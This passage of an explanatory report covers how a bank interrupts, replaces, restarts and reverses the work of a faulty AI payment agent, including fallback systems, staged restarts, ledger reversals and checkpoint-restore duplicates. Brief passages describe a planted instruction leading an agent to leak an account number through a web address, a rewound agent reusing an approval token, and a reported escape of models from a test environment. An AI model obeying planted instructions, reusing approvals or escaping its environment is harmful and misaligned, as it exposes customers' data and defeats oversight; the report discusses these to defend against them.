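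This kind of access is a standing permission, which differs from an emergency mode even though the agent can do the same things under both. An agent that never had write access leaves no queues to freeze, no payments in flight and no customers expecting it to pay their rent. An emergency switch removes powers the agent was just using, and most of the steps above deal with what the agent left unfinished. Singapore AISI's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026) reflects this difference in its companion report on agents, which places least privilege under design and development, and interruptibility under operation and monitoring.

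A bank needs both standing read-only access and a way to restrict agents in an emergency. If most of its agents can only read, it has fewer to restrict. For an outside agent with write access, the bank can withdraw the connection or, if the agent uses the customer's password, end the session and require a new one. The bank cannot cancel the agent's own scheduled tasks, so the agent may try again an hour later. A lasting restriction may also require changing the customer's terms.

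### Where read-only fails

A read-only agent can still give wrong answers. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, which British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal decided in February 2024, a customer asked the airline's website chatbot about reduced fares after his grandmother died. The chatbot told him he could travel first and apply for the reduction within 90 days. The airline's policy, on a page the chatbot linked to, did not allow applications after travel.

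Air Canada refused the refund and argued it was not liable for what the chatbot had told him. The tribunal found the airline responsible for all the information on its website, whether it came from a page or a chatbot, and awarded about C$812, including interest and fees. The chatbot had not changed any account or moved any money. The tribunal handles small claims and its decisions do not bind courts, but a bank would be unwise to expect a different ruling if its chatbot gave a customer the wrong balance.

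The risk rises during an incident because the records themselves are wrong. At 09:45 the payment agent can look up a customer's account and accurately report the recorded balance, which is $150 lower than expected, and the two rent payments listed. A customer who assumes this information is final may cancel another bill to avoid an overdraft. The bank should flag the accounts it is still correcting, so that the agent explains that the balance may change or passes the customer to a person.

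Private data can leak without any write to the bank's records. An agent may retrieve far more than its task requires, and the FSB's draft advises firms to watch for overly broad access to customer records. Data can also leak through web access, because an agent that fetches a page sends the page's address to whoever runs the site. A planted instruction can make the agent put an account number in that address, so the site's owner receives the number while the gateway logs a read. In read-only mode, the agent should therefore lose access to the open web and reach only the logged-in customer's records.

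Some calls that developers class as reads also change records. When a US lender requests a credit report to assess a loan application, the request usually leaves a "hard inquiry" on the consumer's file. Other lenders can see it, and it may lower the consumer's credit score slightly. An agent that repeats the lookup after every timeout could leave several inquiries. Opening a secure message may mark it as read, leading staff to assume someone has dealt with it. Requesting an exchange rate may reserve that rate for a few minutes.

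A well-known failure of this kind followed Google's 2005 release of a tool that sped up browsing by loading the links on a page before the user clicked them. Web standards treat loading a link as a safe action, but some web applications used ordinary links as delete buttons, so the tool deleted users' data by loading those links.

A bank should therefore classify each call by what it does, not by its name or label. It can run the call on a test account, compare every affected record before and after, and put the call on the gateway's permitted list only if nothing but the access log has changed. The bank should also limit how often the agent may read. The duplicate payments began when the bank's systems slowed down, and an agent that checks the status of 2,000 payments every few seconds could slow those systems down again.

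## Keeping the service running and restarting the agent

Switching the payment agent to read-only mode stops the duplicates, but customers in the invented example still place 44 payment orders a minute. Without a replacement, 2,640 orders would pile up in an hour, some of them for rent due that day.

How soon a delay does harm depends on the agent's job. Loan decisions and financial-crime reviews can often wait a day or two, because US rules generally give a bank 30 days to answer a completed loan application or report suspicious activity it has detected. Fraud screening cannot wait. Suppose an agent screens 10,000 payments an hour, including 20 fraudulent ones averaging $500. If the bank stops the agent and releases everything unscreened, it lets through up to $10,000 of fraud an hour. If it holds everything, it delays 9,980 legitimate payments an hour to stop 20 fraudulent ones. A simple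 rule, such as holding only payments to new recipients, would catch some of the fraud and delay far fewer customers.

An interruption costs money even when no payment goes to the wrong place. Barclays expected to pay £5 million to £7.5 million in compensation after a three-day outage in which 56% of online payments failed, according to Finextra's *Monzo develops backup bank to cover outages*.

US banks have begun preparing to stop their own agents. One unnamed source told Reuters (*US banks tighten AI-agent controls after models bypass safety safeguards*, November 2026) that banks were testing backup processes for loan processing, fraud detection and financial-crime reviews, because shutting down an agent can disrupt operations. Four sources said banks were reviewing kill switches that disconnect a faulty agent and identify any processes it has created. Another measure, limiting how much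 work an agent can do, also limits how much a backup has to take over. The banks were reacting to the July escape of OpenAI's models from a test environment, and none had suffered a similar incident. Reuters named no bank running these tests and gave no results, so it is unclear how well the backups work.

A bank can also lose an agent without choosing to stop it. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress in July 2026, would force developers to throttle, suspend or shut down AI systems at risk of causing catastrophic damage. In ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’*, Gary Barlet of the security company Illumio warned that suddenly losing a model could disrupt workflows overnight. Every agent on that model would stop at once, so a second agent on the same model is a poor fallback.

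### What can take over

Staff working by hand are the best fallback for unusual orders and worried customers, but handling high volumes takes many people. If a manual payment takes three minutes, including a colleague's check, 44 payment orders a minute would keep 132 people busy.

An older rule-based system, often the one the agent replaced, can handle far more. For payments, it might be a form in which the customer enters the recipient, amount and date, and a program that submits the order once, with the order number as its idempotency key. It could not interpret "pay my landlord the usual, minus the plumber's bill", so staff would handle orders like that. If the form handled 90% of orders, the bank would need about 13 people for the rest, instead of 132 for all of them. But the bank has to keep the old system current, because fraud rules that nobody has updated for two years will miss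 newer frauds.

Card networks run a rule-based fallback on a large scale, called stand-in processing. When the bank that issued a card cannot answer a payment request in time, the network approves or declines the payment using rules the bank set in advance. These rules can include spending limits, risk thresholds and account balances, according to *Stand-in Processing*, documentation from the card processor Paymentology.

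Banks tend to set cautious rules for stand-in processing, in which the card network approves or declines transactions while a bank is unavailable. According to Visa's *Smarter STIP*, stand-in processing approved 67% of transactions, compared with 93% when the banks were available. In February 2019, a Canadian processor was down for eight hours, and stand-in processing declined all 600,000 transactions. A fallback can therefore work as configured and still leave every customer unable to pay.

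In October 2020 Visa introduced a version of its stand-in processing, which approves or declines payments when a bank can't respond, that uses an AI model trained on the banks' past decisions. Visa reports that the model matches those decisions more than 95% of the time. The model isn't designed to detect fraud, and most of the declines it imitates have other causes, such as too little money in the account. A model trained this way may also learn a bank's mistakes if the bank repeats them for long enough.

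Stand-in processing covers card payments only, and it normally starts when the bank fails to answer. If a faulty agent promptly declines every card, the network still receives valid answers, so stand-in would not normally start. The bank would have to disconnect the agent to trigger it. Stand-in can also start when it should not. On 26 August 2026 the card processor Marqeta found the networks' stand-in deciding transactions that Marqeta's own system should have handled, according to its *STIPs on the Visa Network* (2026).

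A separate minimal system can cover more. The British digital bank Monzo built Monzo Stand-in, which runs on Google's cloud while the main platform runs on Amazon's. According to AWS's *Monzo case study*, Stand-in has 18 services and the main platform has more than 3,000. Monzo puts the cost of keeping Stand-in ready at about 1% of the main platform's.

Monzo wrote the code for Stand-in separately because a copy of the main software might fail in the same way. Lawson (2025), a Monzo engineer, gives the example of the UK air traffic control failure in August 2023. One flight plan caused a critical error in the primary system, then the backup processed the same plan in the same way and failed too. The disruption affected more than 700,000 passengers.

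In August 2024 Monzo switched all its customers to Stand-in during an outage of about an hour. Customers on Stand-in can pay by card, withdraw cash, send and receive bank transfers, check balances and freeze a card. Stand-in also handles direct debits, but other features stop working. American Banker's *Two-hour outage hits Monzo banking services* describes one customer who reported that a subscription payment on a virtual card had failed, and another who could not reach support by phone.

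Stand-in uses a copy of the main records that can be slightly out of date, so it may approve a payment the customer cannot afford. Monzo accepts this risk, which it considers very small. When the main platform returns, it applies Stand-in's payments without deciding again whether to approve them.

Stand-in also treats the data it copies from the main platform as fixed, so a system like it would keep the service running without correcting a faulty agent's errors. If the payment agent had already sent its 240 duplicates, the system would copy the balances that were $150 too low and might decline a card because of them.

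| Fallback | What it can do | What it cannot do |
|---|---|---|
| Staff working by hand | Handle unusual orders and explain problems to customers | Keep up with normal volume unless the bank has enough trained people |
| Older rule-based system | Process standard requests at full volume | Interpret free text, or catch new kinds of fraud without new rules |
| Card networks' stand-in processing | Approve or decline card payments when the bank gives no answer | Make bank transfers or detect wrong answers from the bank |
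| Monzo Stand-in | Run card payments, cash withdrawals, transfers, direct debits and balance checks | Offer the full app, or correct errors copied from the main records |

### When there is no way back

All of these fallbacks require the bank to keep another way of doing the agent's work. TSB, a British bank with about 5.2 million customers, had very little to fall back on when it moved to a new IT platform in April 2018. No AI agent was involved, but a bank that retires its old process when an agent goes live takes a similar risk.

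TSB had been renting its systems from Lloyds Banking Group under a contract that ruled out long-term use once TSB gave notice to migrate. The old platform was disabled very soon after the move. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how UK firms treat customers, concluded in its *Final Notice* (2022) that going back was "technically speaking, essentially impossible". In December 2015, more than two years before the move, TSB's board had discussed the danger of being left without a working platform.

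The new platform went live on Sunday 22 April. That evening TSB took digital banking offline for seven hours because some customers could see other people's accounts. On Monday, 48% of attempted payments on the mobile app and 59% of those through internet banking failed. Some customers saw an error message after a successful payment and paid again, as the payment agent does in the invented example.

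Customers who could not log in phoned instead. TSB had planned for up to 50% more calls, but it received 69,000 by 2pm on Monday, while a configuration fault left it with about a quarter of its intended phone lines. Callers who reached the automated menu waited about 90 minutes, and 70% hung up. Others went to branches, where the new counter software was crashing. The *Final Notice* (2022) from the Prudential Regulation Authority, a UK bank regulator, records that the failure affected all 550 branches. Phones and branches could not serve as fallbacks because they relied on the platform that had failed.

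TSB did not return to normal service until 10 December, more than seven months later. By April 2019 it had received 225,492 complaints and paid £32.7 million in redress. The two regulators fined it a combined £48.65 million. In 2023 the PRA also fined Carlos Abarca, TSB's former chief information officer, £81,620 (*Final Notice*, 2023).

TSB had rehearsed for incidents, but its exercises assumed that staff would fix problems within a few days, and its written instructions covered only the first 48 hours. The PRA found that rehearsals with TSB's IT provider and that provider's suppliers could have revealed the gaps. A bank that plans to do a failed agent's work by hand should therefore ask how long its staff could keep doing it, because finding the cause and testing a repair may take weeks.

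### Keeping staff able to take over

A fallback that relies on staff may weaken without anyone noticing. EthicAI, a British company that assesses how organisations govern AI, objected in its *Response to Consultation* that the FSB's June draft assumes firms can return to manual work without considering whether staff still know how to do it. If banks rely on the same AI providers and redesign their work in similar ways, staff across the whole sector could lose these skills at the same time. EthicAI sells assurance services and offered no measurements of skill loss in banks. The concern is still plausible because someone who has not processed a wire transfer by hand for two years will be slower at it and more likely to make mistakes.

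EthicAI recommends a register of tasks that depend on AI, "AI-off" drills for critical work, and checks that staff have kept their skills. Drills test everything at once, including whether employees' logins still work and whether the phone lines can cope. But they are rare, and one held on a quiet morning may look nothing like a real failure. They can also leave out most staff, as TSB's major-incident exercises did by involving only senior executives.

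Reserved manual work gives staff regular practice by sending them a random share of orders every day, even while the agent is working well. In the invented example, customers place about 21,000 orders in an eight-hour day. Reserving 2% gives staff about 420 orders, which take 21 hours, or roughly a day's work for three people. Each of the 132 people who might have to take over would handle about three orders a day. The sample should include some awkward orders, because those are the ones a rule-based system will pass to staff.

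Monzo treats its software fallback, Stand-in, in much the same way. It always has a small number of customers using Stand-in, and it compares Stand-in's decisions on a share of real payments with the main platform's. A bank could compare its staff's decisions with the agent's and might find faults in either.

Drills and reserved work cannot replace staff who have left. If a bank has cut its payments team from 130 people to 15, those 15 may clear only five orders a minute, even if they are excellent. The bank then needs a rule-based system to handle the rest, or a smaller role for the agent.

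### Restarting in stages

The bank should not restart the agent just because its own systems are fast again. In its *Response to Consultation*, DX Research Group, the company behind the DX Terminal Pro trading event, recommended to the FSB a staged recovery that requires reconciliation, regression testing (checking that a repair has not broken anything else) and explicit re-authorisation. The response did not set criteria for each step, so the criteria below are illustrative.

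The bank must reconcile all 2,000 of the morning's payments with customers' orders before the agent sends another. It should find 1,760 correct payments and 240 duplicates, with no payment's status still unknown. It must also label each duplicate and bar the agent from acting on it. The bank can restart the agent before all the money is returned, since some recalls may take weeks.

The fallback's payments belong in the same count. If it ran for four hours, it paid about 10,560 orders. The agent's queue may still list them as open, so the bank has to close them before restarting the agent.

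Next, the bank finds the cause, which here is that the agent gives each retry a new key. Speeding up the systems would leave that fault in place, and duplicate payments could recur the next time the systems slowed down. A better repair is to have ordinary software derive the key from the customer's order number, so that the payment system rejects a second payment however the agent words the request. The bank can move on once it has reproduced the fault on a test copy and confirmed that the repair prevents it.

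The bank then replays the morning on the test copy, with the same delays and missing replies. It uses the 240 orders that went wrong to test the repair, and the other 1,760 to check that the repair hasn't broken anything else. One replay without failures isn't enough, because an agent may behave differently on each run. By the usual statistical rule of thumb, the true failure rate could still be a little over 1% after 240 trials with no failures. Running each order ten times without a failure would lower that limit to about 0.1%, although the bank learns less from repeating an order than from testing a different one.

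A named person who did not build the repair then re-authorises the agent. The authorisation should record the model, instructions, tools and limits that the bank tested, and it should lapse if any of them changes. The bank should not announce a restart date until the tests are complete. TSB announced a new migration period nine days after deciding to re-plan the project, before it had finished the new plan.

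Naresh Raheja, a former OCC official, told Reuters that agents can behave after deployment in ways that validation did not reveal. The bank therefore raises the agent's limits gradually. The table assumes that the original fault returns and duplicates 12% of payments, and that the bank takes five minutes to notice it and stop the agent.

| Stage | Limit on payments a minute | Exposure if the fault returns | Condition for moving up |
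|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow: the agent proposes, the fallback pays | 0 | $0 | One full day with every difference explained |
| Low limit | 5 | $450 | Two days and 100 timeouts without a duplicate |
| Medium limit | 20 | $1,800 | One week, including a busy payday, without a duplicate |
| Normal operation | 50 | $4,500 | None, but the tighter monitoring stays for a month |

The condition about timeouts matters because the agent worked correctly until the systems slowed down, so two days without a slowdown would barely test the repair. If too few timeouts happen naturally, the bank can cause some by withholding confirmations for payments between its own test accounts.

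While the agent is limited to five payments a minute, the fallback still has to process the other 39 orders, so the bank still needs its extra staff after the agent restarts. A duplicate payment at any stage puts the agent back in read-only mode, and the bank goes back to looking for the cause.

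## Undoing actions inside the firm's own systems

When the bank in the invented example froze the agent's queues, it removed 90 of the 240 duplicate payments from the unsent ACH batch. The remaining 150 included 100 transfers between two accounts at the bank. The bank can't simply delete these transfers, but they are the easiest completed payments to correct because it keeps both accounts and doesn't need another institution's agreement, as it would for a recall.

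### Why a bank adds to its ledger instead of erasing

A ledger is the bank's record of every movement of money. Each transfer appears as two entries, one that takes money from the payer's account and one that adds the same amount to the recipient's. To correct a duplicate transfer, the bank posts a new pair of entries in the opposite direction.

| Time | Entry | Payer's account | Recipient's account |
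|---|---|---|---|
| 09:10 | Payment the customer ordered | −$150 | +$150 |
| 09:12 | Duplicate | −$150 | +$150 |
| 11:00 | Reversal of the 09:12 payment | +$150 | −$150 |

Both accounts end up where a single payment would have left them, and the record still shows what went wrong and when. If the bank erased the 09:12 entries, it could no longer explain why it had declined the payer's card at 09:30. Helland (2007), in *Accountants Don't Use Erasers*, calls this kind of record "append-only". Jim Gray, a database researcher who helped define the modern transaction, told The Register, in *Deconstructing databases with Jim Gray* (2006), that designers of workflow software had largely come to agree with accountants that once a transaction has gone through, the best anyone can do is run a new one that reverses its effects.

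Restoring the bank's ledger from an 08:59 backup would erase its records of the 1,760 correct payments along with the duplicates, and of every salary, card purchase and cash withdrawal since then. It looks like a quicker fix, but the cash would still be gone from the machines, and other banks would still have records of the payments they had received.

Even inside one bank, other people's actions soon depend on a wrong entry. A recipient spends the extra $150 at a shop, and the shop uses it to pay a supplier. Removing the duplicate as if it had never existed would mean cancelling the purchase too, then the supplier's payment, and so on. Korth, Levy and Silberschatz (1990), in *A Formal Approach to Recovery by Compensating Transactions*, call this "cascading aborts". Databases usually prevent it by hiding a transaction's results until it is complete, then treating it as permanent. That leaves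 no way to undo a transaction that was processed correctly but turns out to be a mistake, and the payment system processed each of the 240 duplicates as a valid payment.

A compensating transaction cancels the effects of an earlier transaction and leaves other people's later work alone. The result may differ from what would have existed if the earlier transaction had never happened. When a customer returns goods, for example, the shop may already have ordered a replacement from its supplier and added the customer to a mailing list. The shop needs a policy on whether to cancel the order and whether to give a refund or store credit, because these choices can't be derived from the database.

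### Sagas: pairing each step with its undo

A bank's database can post both halves of a transfer as one transaction, so that both happen or neither does. It can't do this for a task that runs through several systems and takes minutes or days. Long tasks were tying up databases and delaying shorter transactions, so Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987), in *Sagas*, proposed splitting each one into a sequence of short transactions and letting other work run in between. The system guarantees that either every step completes or compensating transactions make up for the completed steps.

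Suppose a customer asks an agent to open a savings account, move $500 into it and add $50 every month.

| Step | Compensating action |
|---|---|
| Open the savings account | Close it |
| Transfer $500 into it | Transfer $500 back |
| Set up the monthly transfer | Cancel the monthly transfer |
| Email the customer a confirmation | None, only a second email with a correction |

If the third step fails, the bank has to return the $500 before it closes the account, because it can't close an account with money in it. In general, the bank undoes a step only after it has undone everything that depends on that step. In pseudocode:

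```
completed = empty list, saved to disk

for each step in the saga:
    result = run the step, with key = order number + step name
    if result is unknown:
        result = look up what really happened
    if result is success:
        add the step to completed
    if result is failure:
        for each step in completed, last one first:
            run its compensating action,
                with key = order number + step name + "undo"
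            if it keeps failing, alert a person
        stop
```

Steps that don't depend on each other can be undone in any order or at the same time, according to Microsoft's *Compensating Transaction pattern*, a guide for software developers. The guide warns that compensating actions, which undo earlier steps, can fail too. The program therefore saves its progress and gives each undo a key, so that it can resume after a crash without refunding anyone twice. Korth, Levy and Silberschatz write that a compensation must finish once it has begun.

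The email comes last because nothing can undo it. Microsoft recommends placing irreversible steps after all the critical checks have succeeded.

Sagas have two weaknesses that matter for a bank. Other people can see and use the results of each step before the saga is complete, so the customer might spend part of the $500 before the bank tries to move it back. The program above also starts undoing only when a step fails, so it would not have undone the 240 duplicates, which all succeeded. Microsoft's version also lets a later request cancel a completed operation. A bank therefore needs to keep the undo information after the task ends, so that it can act on a fault that a reconciliation finds hours later.

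### How a restored agent can pay twice

In the pseudocode, ordinary software builds each idempotency key from the order number, so a repeated request always carries the same key. An agent that writes its own requests may not repeat them exactly, so a retry may carry a different key. The payment agent duplicated payments this way when replies timed out, and restoring an agent after a crash can also cause duplicates.

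Many agent frameworks, the software used to build agents, save checkpoints, copies of the agent's state from which it can resume. In *ACRFence*, Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) describe an agent that generates a reference number and uses it to send $500 to Bob. The agent then asks a service that Bob controls to confirm receipt, and a malformed reply crashes the agent. The framework restores the checkpoint from before the transfer. The agent now has no record of the payment, so it generates a new reference number and pays again. The bank accepts both transfers because their reference numbers differ, and Bob receives $1,000.

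The usual protections rely on a program retrying with an identical request. A language model may send a different one, even with its randomness setting at zero, because rounding differences in the graphics processors can change the text it produces. Zheng and colleagues tested Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, running on the model Qwen3-32B, with a simulated bank. All 10 runs that were restored from a checkpoint produced a duplicate transfer, and none of the 10 runs without a restore did. They tested one model and placed the checkpoints just before the transfer, so the result shows that the fault is easy to trigger, but not how often it happens in practice.

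They also found a similar problem with approvals. A manager approves the deletion of one customer's data, and the agent receives a single-use digital token and uses it to delete the data. An employee then rewinds the agent to the moment before the deletion, when it still held the token, and tells it to delete a different customer's data. The second deletion succeeded in both attempts when the server checked only that the token was genuine. When the server kept a list of used tokens, it refused every reuse. If a bank requires human approval for large payments, the payment system itself should therefore record which approvals the agent has used.

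Zheng and colleagues surveyed 12 agent frameworks and found reports of repeated actions, including repeated charges, or similar faults in all of them. None of the frameworks guaranteed that a tool call would take effect exactly once.

### Preventing the repeat

For payments that customers order, the simplest remedy is the one the bank chose before restarting its agent, which was to have ordinary software derive a key from the order number. This works less well when the agent itself decides to make the payment. If the agent refunds an overdraft fee, software can derive the key from the ledger entry for that fee. But a $25 goodwill payment may have no such entry, and then a person or a system has to judge whether two requests are for the same payment.

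ACRFence, a proposed tool, would make that judgement by sitting between the agent and its tools and recording every irreversible call. After a restore, a second language model would compare the recipient and amount in each new call with the record, ignoring details such as reference numbers. If the calls matched, the agent would get the original reply and no second payment would go out. If they differed, ACRFence would block the call until someone explicitly started a new branch of work. Zheng and colleagues have not built it, and they acknowledge that the second model could misjudge a call or be deceived by an attacker. *Resume Means Resume* (2026) tests how five frameworks behave on resuming and supplies a related remedy, a working repair for the component that saves checkpoints.

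*Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) delays an agent's actions until it has checked the whole task. It makes file changes on a private copy and holds emails, payments and other outside actions in an outbox. In 45 test tasks that each contained a harmful action, Cordon stopped all 45 actions before they took effect, while versions of existing defences stopped 14. The researchers designed the tasks themselves, around leaked secrets, unsafe file changes and mass deletions, so the result is little evidence of how well Cordon would stop harmful payments.

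Cordon's rule for crashes would help a payment agent more. If an action has been sent but its outcome is unknown, the system resends it only with evidence that the first attempt did not complete. Otherwise, it flags the action for audit or compensation. Under this rule, many of the morning's timeouts would have gone to staff for review instead of causing second payments. The agent could still request the same payment again in different words, and none of Cordon's nine rules covers duplicates, so a bank would need to add one that does.

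*Planarian* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that saves the agent's files and running programs and, for each change to an outside service, records an action that would reverse it. A rollback restores the local copy and runs the recorded reversals together, so that the agent's report of its work doesn't contradict the database. The system added 1% to 3% to the time administrative tasks took. For databases, it keeps the original values of the rows the agent changed. Writing an old value back is safe if nobody else has touched the row, but on an account balance it would wipe out every later deposit and withdrawal. A bank using such a system would have to record opposite entries as the reversal, not old balances.

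### Robust Agent Compensation

*Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues, 2026) tests a recovery layer that developers can add to an existing agent. Earlier work relied on a language model to plan the recovery. RAC uses ordinary code to decide what to undo and in what order, though it still calls a model at several points.

RAC intercepts every tool call and writes its start, its result and any error to a log. Suppose an agent books a flight and a hotel, and then the car booking fails:

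1. **Retry.** If the error looks temporary, RAC tries the car booking again, with increasing pauses so as not to overload the service.
2. **Alternative.** If that fails, RAC asks a language model for another tool that could do the job and runs it.
3. **Rollback.** If that also fails, RAC reconstructs from the log which actions depended on which. It then cancels the hotel and the flight, dependent actions first, using details such as the confirmation number from the original bookings.

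RAC then adds a description of what happened to the agent's context, so that the agent can decide what to do next. To find the action that cancels a booking, RAC looks for a pairing that a developer has specified in the agent's settings or the tool's description. If there is none, it queries a language model.

The researchers compared RAC with a plain agent, with the same agent given written instructions on recovery, and with SagaLLM, which uses a language model to plan a task and its compensating actions in advance. Most tests ran on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, three times per task. The researchers added tool failures to τ²-bench, which simulates customer service. They also added three tasks to REALM-Bench, which contains planning problems such as scheduling and logistics. These tasks included failures that the instructions did not mention.

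The table compares RAC with SagaLLM on τ²-bench and the three new tasks. Tokens are the pieces of text a model processes, and they largely determine the cost of running it.

| Task | Success, RAC / SagaLLM | Tokens, RAC / SagaLLM | Seconds, RAC / SagaLLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline customer service | 97% / 97% | 77,000 / 80,000 | 50 / 76 |
| Retail customer service | 100% / 98% | 66,000 / 71,000 | 22 / 65 |
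| Telecom customer service | 99% / 100% | 176,000 / 100,000 | 58 / 32 |
| Machines that fail temporarily | 3 of 3 / 1 of 3 | 9,000 / 71,000 | 18 / 532 |
| Machines that fail for good | 3 of 3 / 2 of 3 | 76,000 / 80,000 | 58 / 202 |
| Three flight bookings, the third of which fails | 2 of 3 / 1 of 3 | 189,000 / 95,000 | 74 / 173 |

Perera and colleagues report that RAC is 1.5 to 8 times better, or more, than AI-planned recovery in both time and tokens on complex problems. RAC was clearly faster on the five original REALM-Bench tasks they used, taking 14 to 32 seconds against SagaLLM's 106 to 646. It also used far fewer tokens on those tasks, but about the same number when machines failed permanently and twice as many for the flight bookings. The telecom comparison, in which RAC completed 99% of requests and SagaLLM 2%, is unfair because τ²-bench also counts handing a request to a person as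 a success.

SagaLLM's results also come from a version that Perera and colleagues had to repair, because the published code failed and its developers did not reply. With the limits on tokens and planning removed, this version got stuck on the permanently failing machines. It replanned ten times, used 5 million tokens and carried out about 34,000 unnecessary compensating actions before it stopped. If those actions had been refunds, the recovery attempt would have done far more damage than the original fault.

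On the five original REALM-Bench tasks, whose instructions describe the possible failures, the plain agent succeeded in all 15 runs and usually used no more tokens than RAC. RAC did better on the unexpected failures, where the plain agent failed all nine runs.

The flight bookings are the closest of these tasks to a bank's problem, because the agent has to undo two successful actions after a third one fails. RAC failed one run in three. It also recorded 15 compensating actions, although two cancellations per run would have been enough, and a bank would have to check every extra one. With OpenAI's newer GPT-5.4, RAC and every other system failed all three runs. The researchers attribute the poorer results to hallucinations, and three runs are too few to rank the models. By default in these tests, RAC let a language model choose the compensating action and its inputs, so a fixed procedure could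 still carry out the wrong one. A bank should itself specify which compensating action goes with each original action.

The sequence for payments should also change. If an instant payment times out, a retry is harmless if it carries the same idempotency key. But the next stage might have the agent send a wire instead, and if the instant payment had gone through, the customer would pay twice. RAC would therefore need to look up the first attempt before trying anything else. RAC also currently rolls back everything in the agent's log, so a single log for the whole morning would lead it to reverse the 1,760 correct payments too. A separate log for each customer's order would avoid this.

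### Tools that have no undo

If RAC finds no compensating action for a tool, it treats the tool as having no side effects. Perera and colleagues defend this simplification by arguing that a command that prints text has no compensating action, and an agent that stopped with an error after every such command would be useless. They also argue that no compensation system can do anything about an action that has no undo, and they leave better solutions to future work.

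For a bank, this assumption fails in the most dangerous cases. A tool may have no undo because it does nothing that needs undoing, like a balance lookup, or because what it does is final, like a wire. RAC would treat the two alike. Suppose an agent moves $150 from a customer's savings account to her checking account, wires it to a recipient and then fails to update the order. RAC reverses the internal transfer but skips the wire because it has no undo. The wire has already taken the $150 out of the checking account, so the reversal takes out a second $150 and may overdraw the account. If the rollback report doesn't mention the wire, the agent may conclude that no money has gone out and send it again.

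Nothing can reverse a wire transfer automatically, but software can keep the agent from overlooking it. A bank can classify its tools in advance by whether their actions can be reversed, and treat any unclassified tool as irreversible.

| Type of tool | Example | What happens in a rollback |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed read-only | Look up a balance | Nothing |
| Has a compensating action | Transfer between accounts at the bank | The software runs the paired action |
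| Has no compensating action | Wire, email, release of personal data | The software stops the agent and alerts staff |
| Not yet classified | A newly added payment tool | The same as for a wire |

This also answers the researchers' objection about printing, because someone only has to mark the print command as harmless once, and it never raises an error. The bank can reuse the tests that produced its list of permitted read calls. It would do well to ask for approval before an agent uses any tool in the last two rows.

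### What restoring the agent itself would fix

A bank might also restore the agent's own state to what it was just before the fault. This would have been enough in 35 of the 95 failed runs that Wang and colleagues examined. In 56, the mistake was in the plan, the task description or the rule for when to stop, so the restored agent would have repeated it. In the other four, the fault had also spread to state that the agents shared. Nobody reran the tasks to test these judgements. Restoring the agent would probably be enough in a smaller share of failures when agents move money, because it does not reverse a payment.

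The payment agent belongs with the 56. Its fault is in how it handles timeouts, and that fault was already present at 08:59. Restoring it would also erase its memory of the morning's 2,000 payments, so it might pay those orders again.

Rewinding an agent works better when its environment can be rewound too. Yu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection*, rewound both in simulated tasks and let the agent keep notes on what it had learned from the failed attempt. Average success rose by up to 6.57 percentage points. A bank can't rewind its customers' actions, so after a restore the agent needs an up-to-date list of completed payments from the payment system as well as its own notes.

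Few researchers have worked on this problem. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) surveys 435 works on agents that keep information between tasks. Of these, 269 deal with retrieving stored information and only 27 have any rollback mechanism. Some of the 27 only correct the agent's own memory, and the survey describes mechanisms that undo an outside effect, such as a payment, as rarer still. The survey dates from June, before Planarian appeared, and is not exhaustive. A bank that buys an agent framework in late 2026 should still assume that the framework can't undo payments until the vendor demonstrates otherwise.

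### Reversing the 100 in-house transfers

In the invented example, the bank leaves the agent in read-only mode and uses an ordinary program to find the duplicates. The program takes the agent's 2,000 payments from the payment system and the 1,760 orders that customers placed. It groups both by payer, recipient and amount, and for each group it calculates:

duplicates = payments made − payments ordered

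A customer who did order two payments of $150 to the same person has two orders and two payments, so the result is zero. Across all groups, the program finds 1,520 orders with one payment and 240 with two, which accounts for all 2,000 payments. It treats the later payment of each pair as the duplicate because the earlier one has the time the customer expects to see. Of the 240 duplicates, 100 are in-house transfers, which total $15,000 if we assume for simplicity that each is worth $150.

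Before reversing anything, the program checks whether any recipients have already sent the money back. Three have, so it leaves those transfers alone. Of the other 97 recipients, 96 still have the money. For each, the program posts the opposite pair of entries, with a reference to the duplicate and a key made from its payment number. The key prevents the same reversal from being posted twice, so if the program crashes after 60 reversals, staff can run it again from the beginning. The program checks the recipient's balance and posts the entries in one transaction, so that the recipient can't withdraw the money in between.

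One recipient has already spent the duplicate $150. He had $40 in his account that morning, received $150 twice and withdrew $300 in cash at 09:50, so he is back to $40. A reversal would leave him $110 overdrawn, and the bank might then charge him a fee or decline his next bill payment because of its own mistake. The account terms and the law determine whether the bank may take the money without his consent, so it should check both before it debits any of the recipients.

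The payer shouldn't have to wait for the recipient to repay, so the bank refunds her $150 at once from a suspense account, which holds amounts it has yet to settle. It then asks the recipient for the money. If he pays $50 a month, the suspense account is clear after three months. If he never pays, the bank moves the $150 to its losses. In either case, the bank records what happened in new entries.

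| Position when the program runs | Transfers | What the bank posts | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recipient still has the money | 96 | Opposite entries on both accounts | $14,400 |
| Recipient has already returned it | 3 | Nothing | $450 |
| Recipient has spent it | 1 | Refund to the payer from the suspense account | $150 |

The duplicates may also have caused payers other problems while their balances were too low. Korth, Levy and Silberschatz judge a compensating transaction by comparing the actual history with a hypothetical one that leaves out the mistaken transaction, and the bank can do the same for each payer's account. Suppose one customer had $170 after her real payment and $20 after the duplicate. The bank then declined her $60 electricity bill and charged a $30 fee. Without the duplicate, she would have paid the bill and owed no fee. The bank refunds the fee with another new entry.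 It asks her before paying the bill, because she may already have paid it some other way.

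## Getting money back through payment systems

The other 140 duplicates were addressed to accounts at other banks: 90 batch payments, 40 instant payments and 10 wires, worth $21,000 in total. The bank can't post an opposite entry on an account at another bank, so it has to follow the rules of the payment rail, the system that carries money between institutions. Those rules determine who may ask for the money, on what grounds and how soon, and whether the recipient can refuse.

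### Batch payments

Once an ACH batch has left the bank, the bank can send a reversal, a new entry that takes the money back out of the recipient's account. Nacha, which writes the ACH rules, lists the permitted reasons in *Reversals and Enforcement*, including a duplicate payment, a wrong recipient, a wrong amount and some wrong dates. Either the sender or its bank can start a reversal, which must reach the receiving bank within five banking days after the original payment settled. If a duplicate settles on a Tuesday, the last day is normally the following Tuesday.

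Stockman Bank's customer page *Reversals* explains that a payee must receive notice of a reversal but need not authorise the debit. It also says senders must act within 24 hours of discovering the error.

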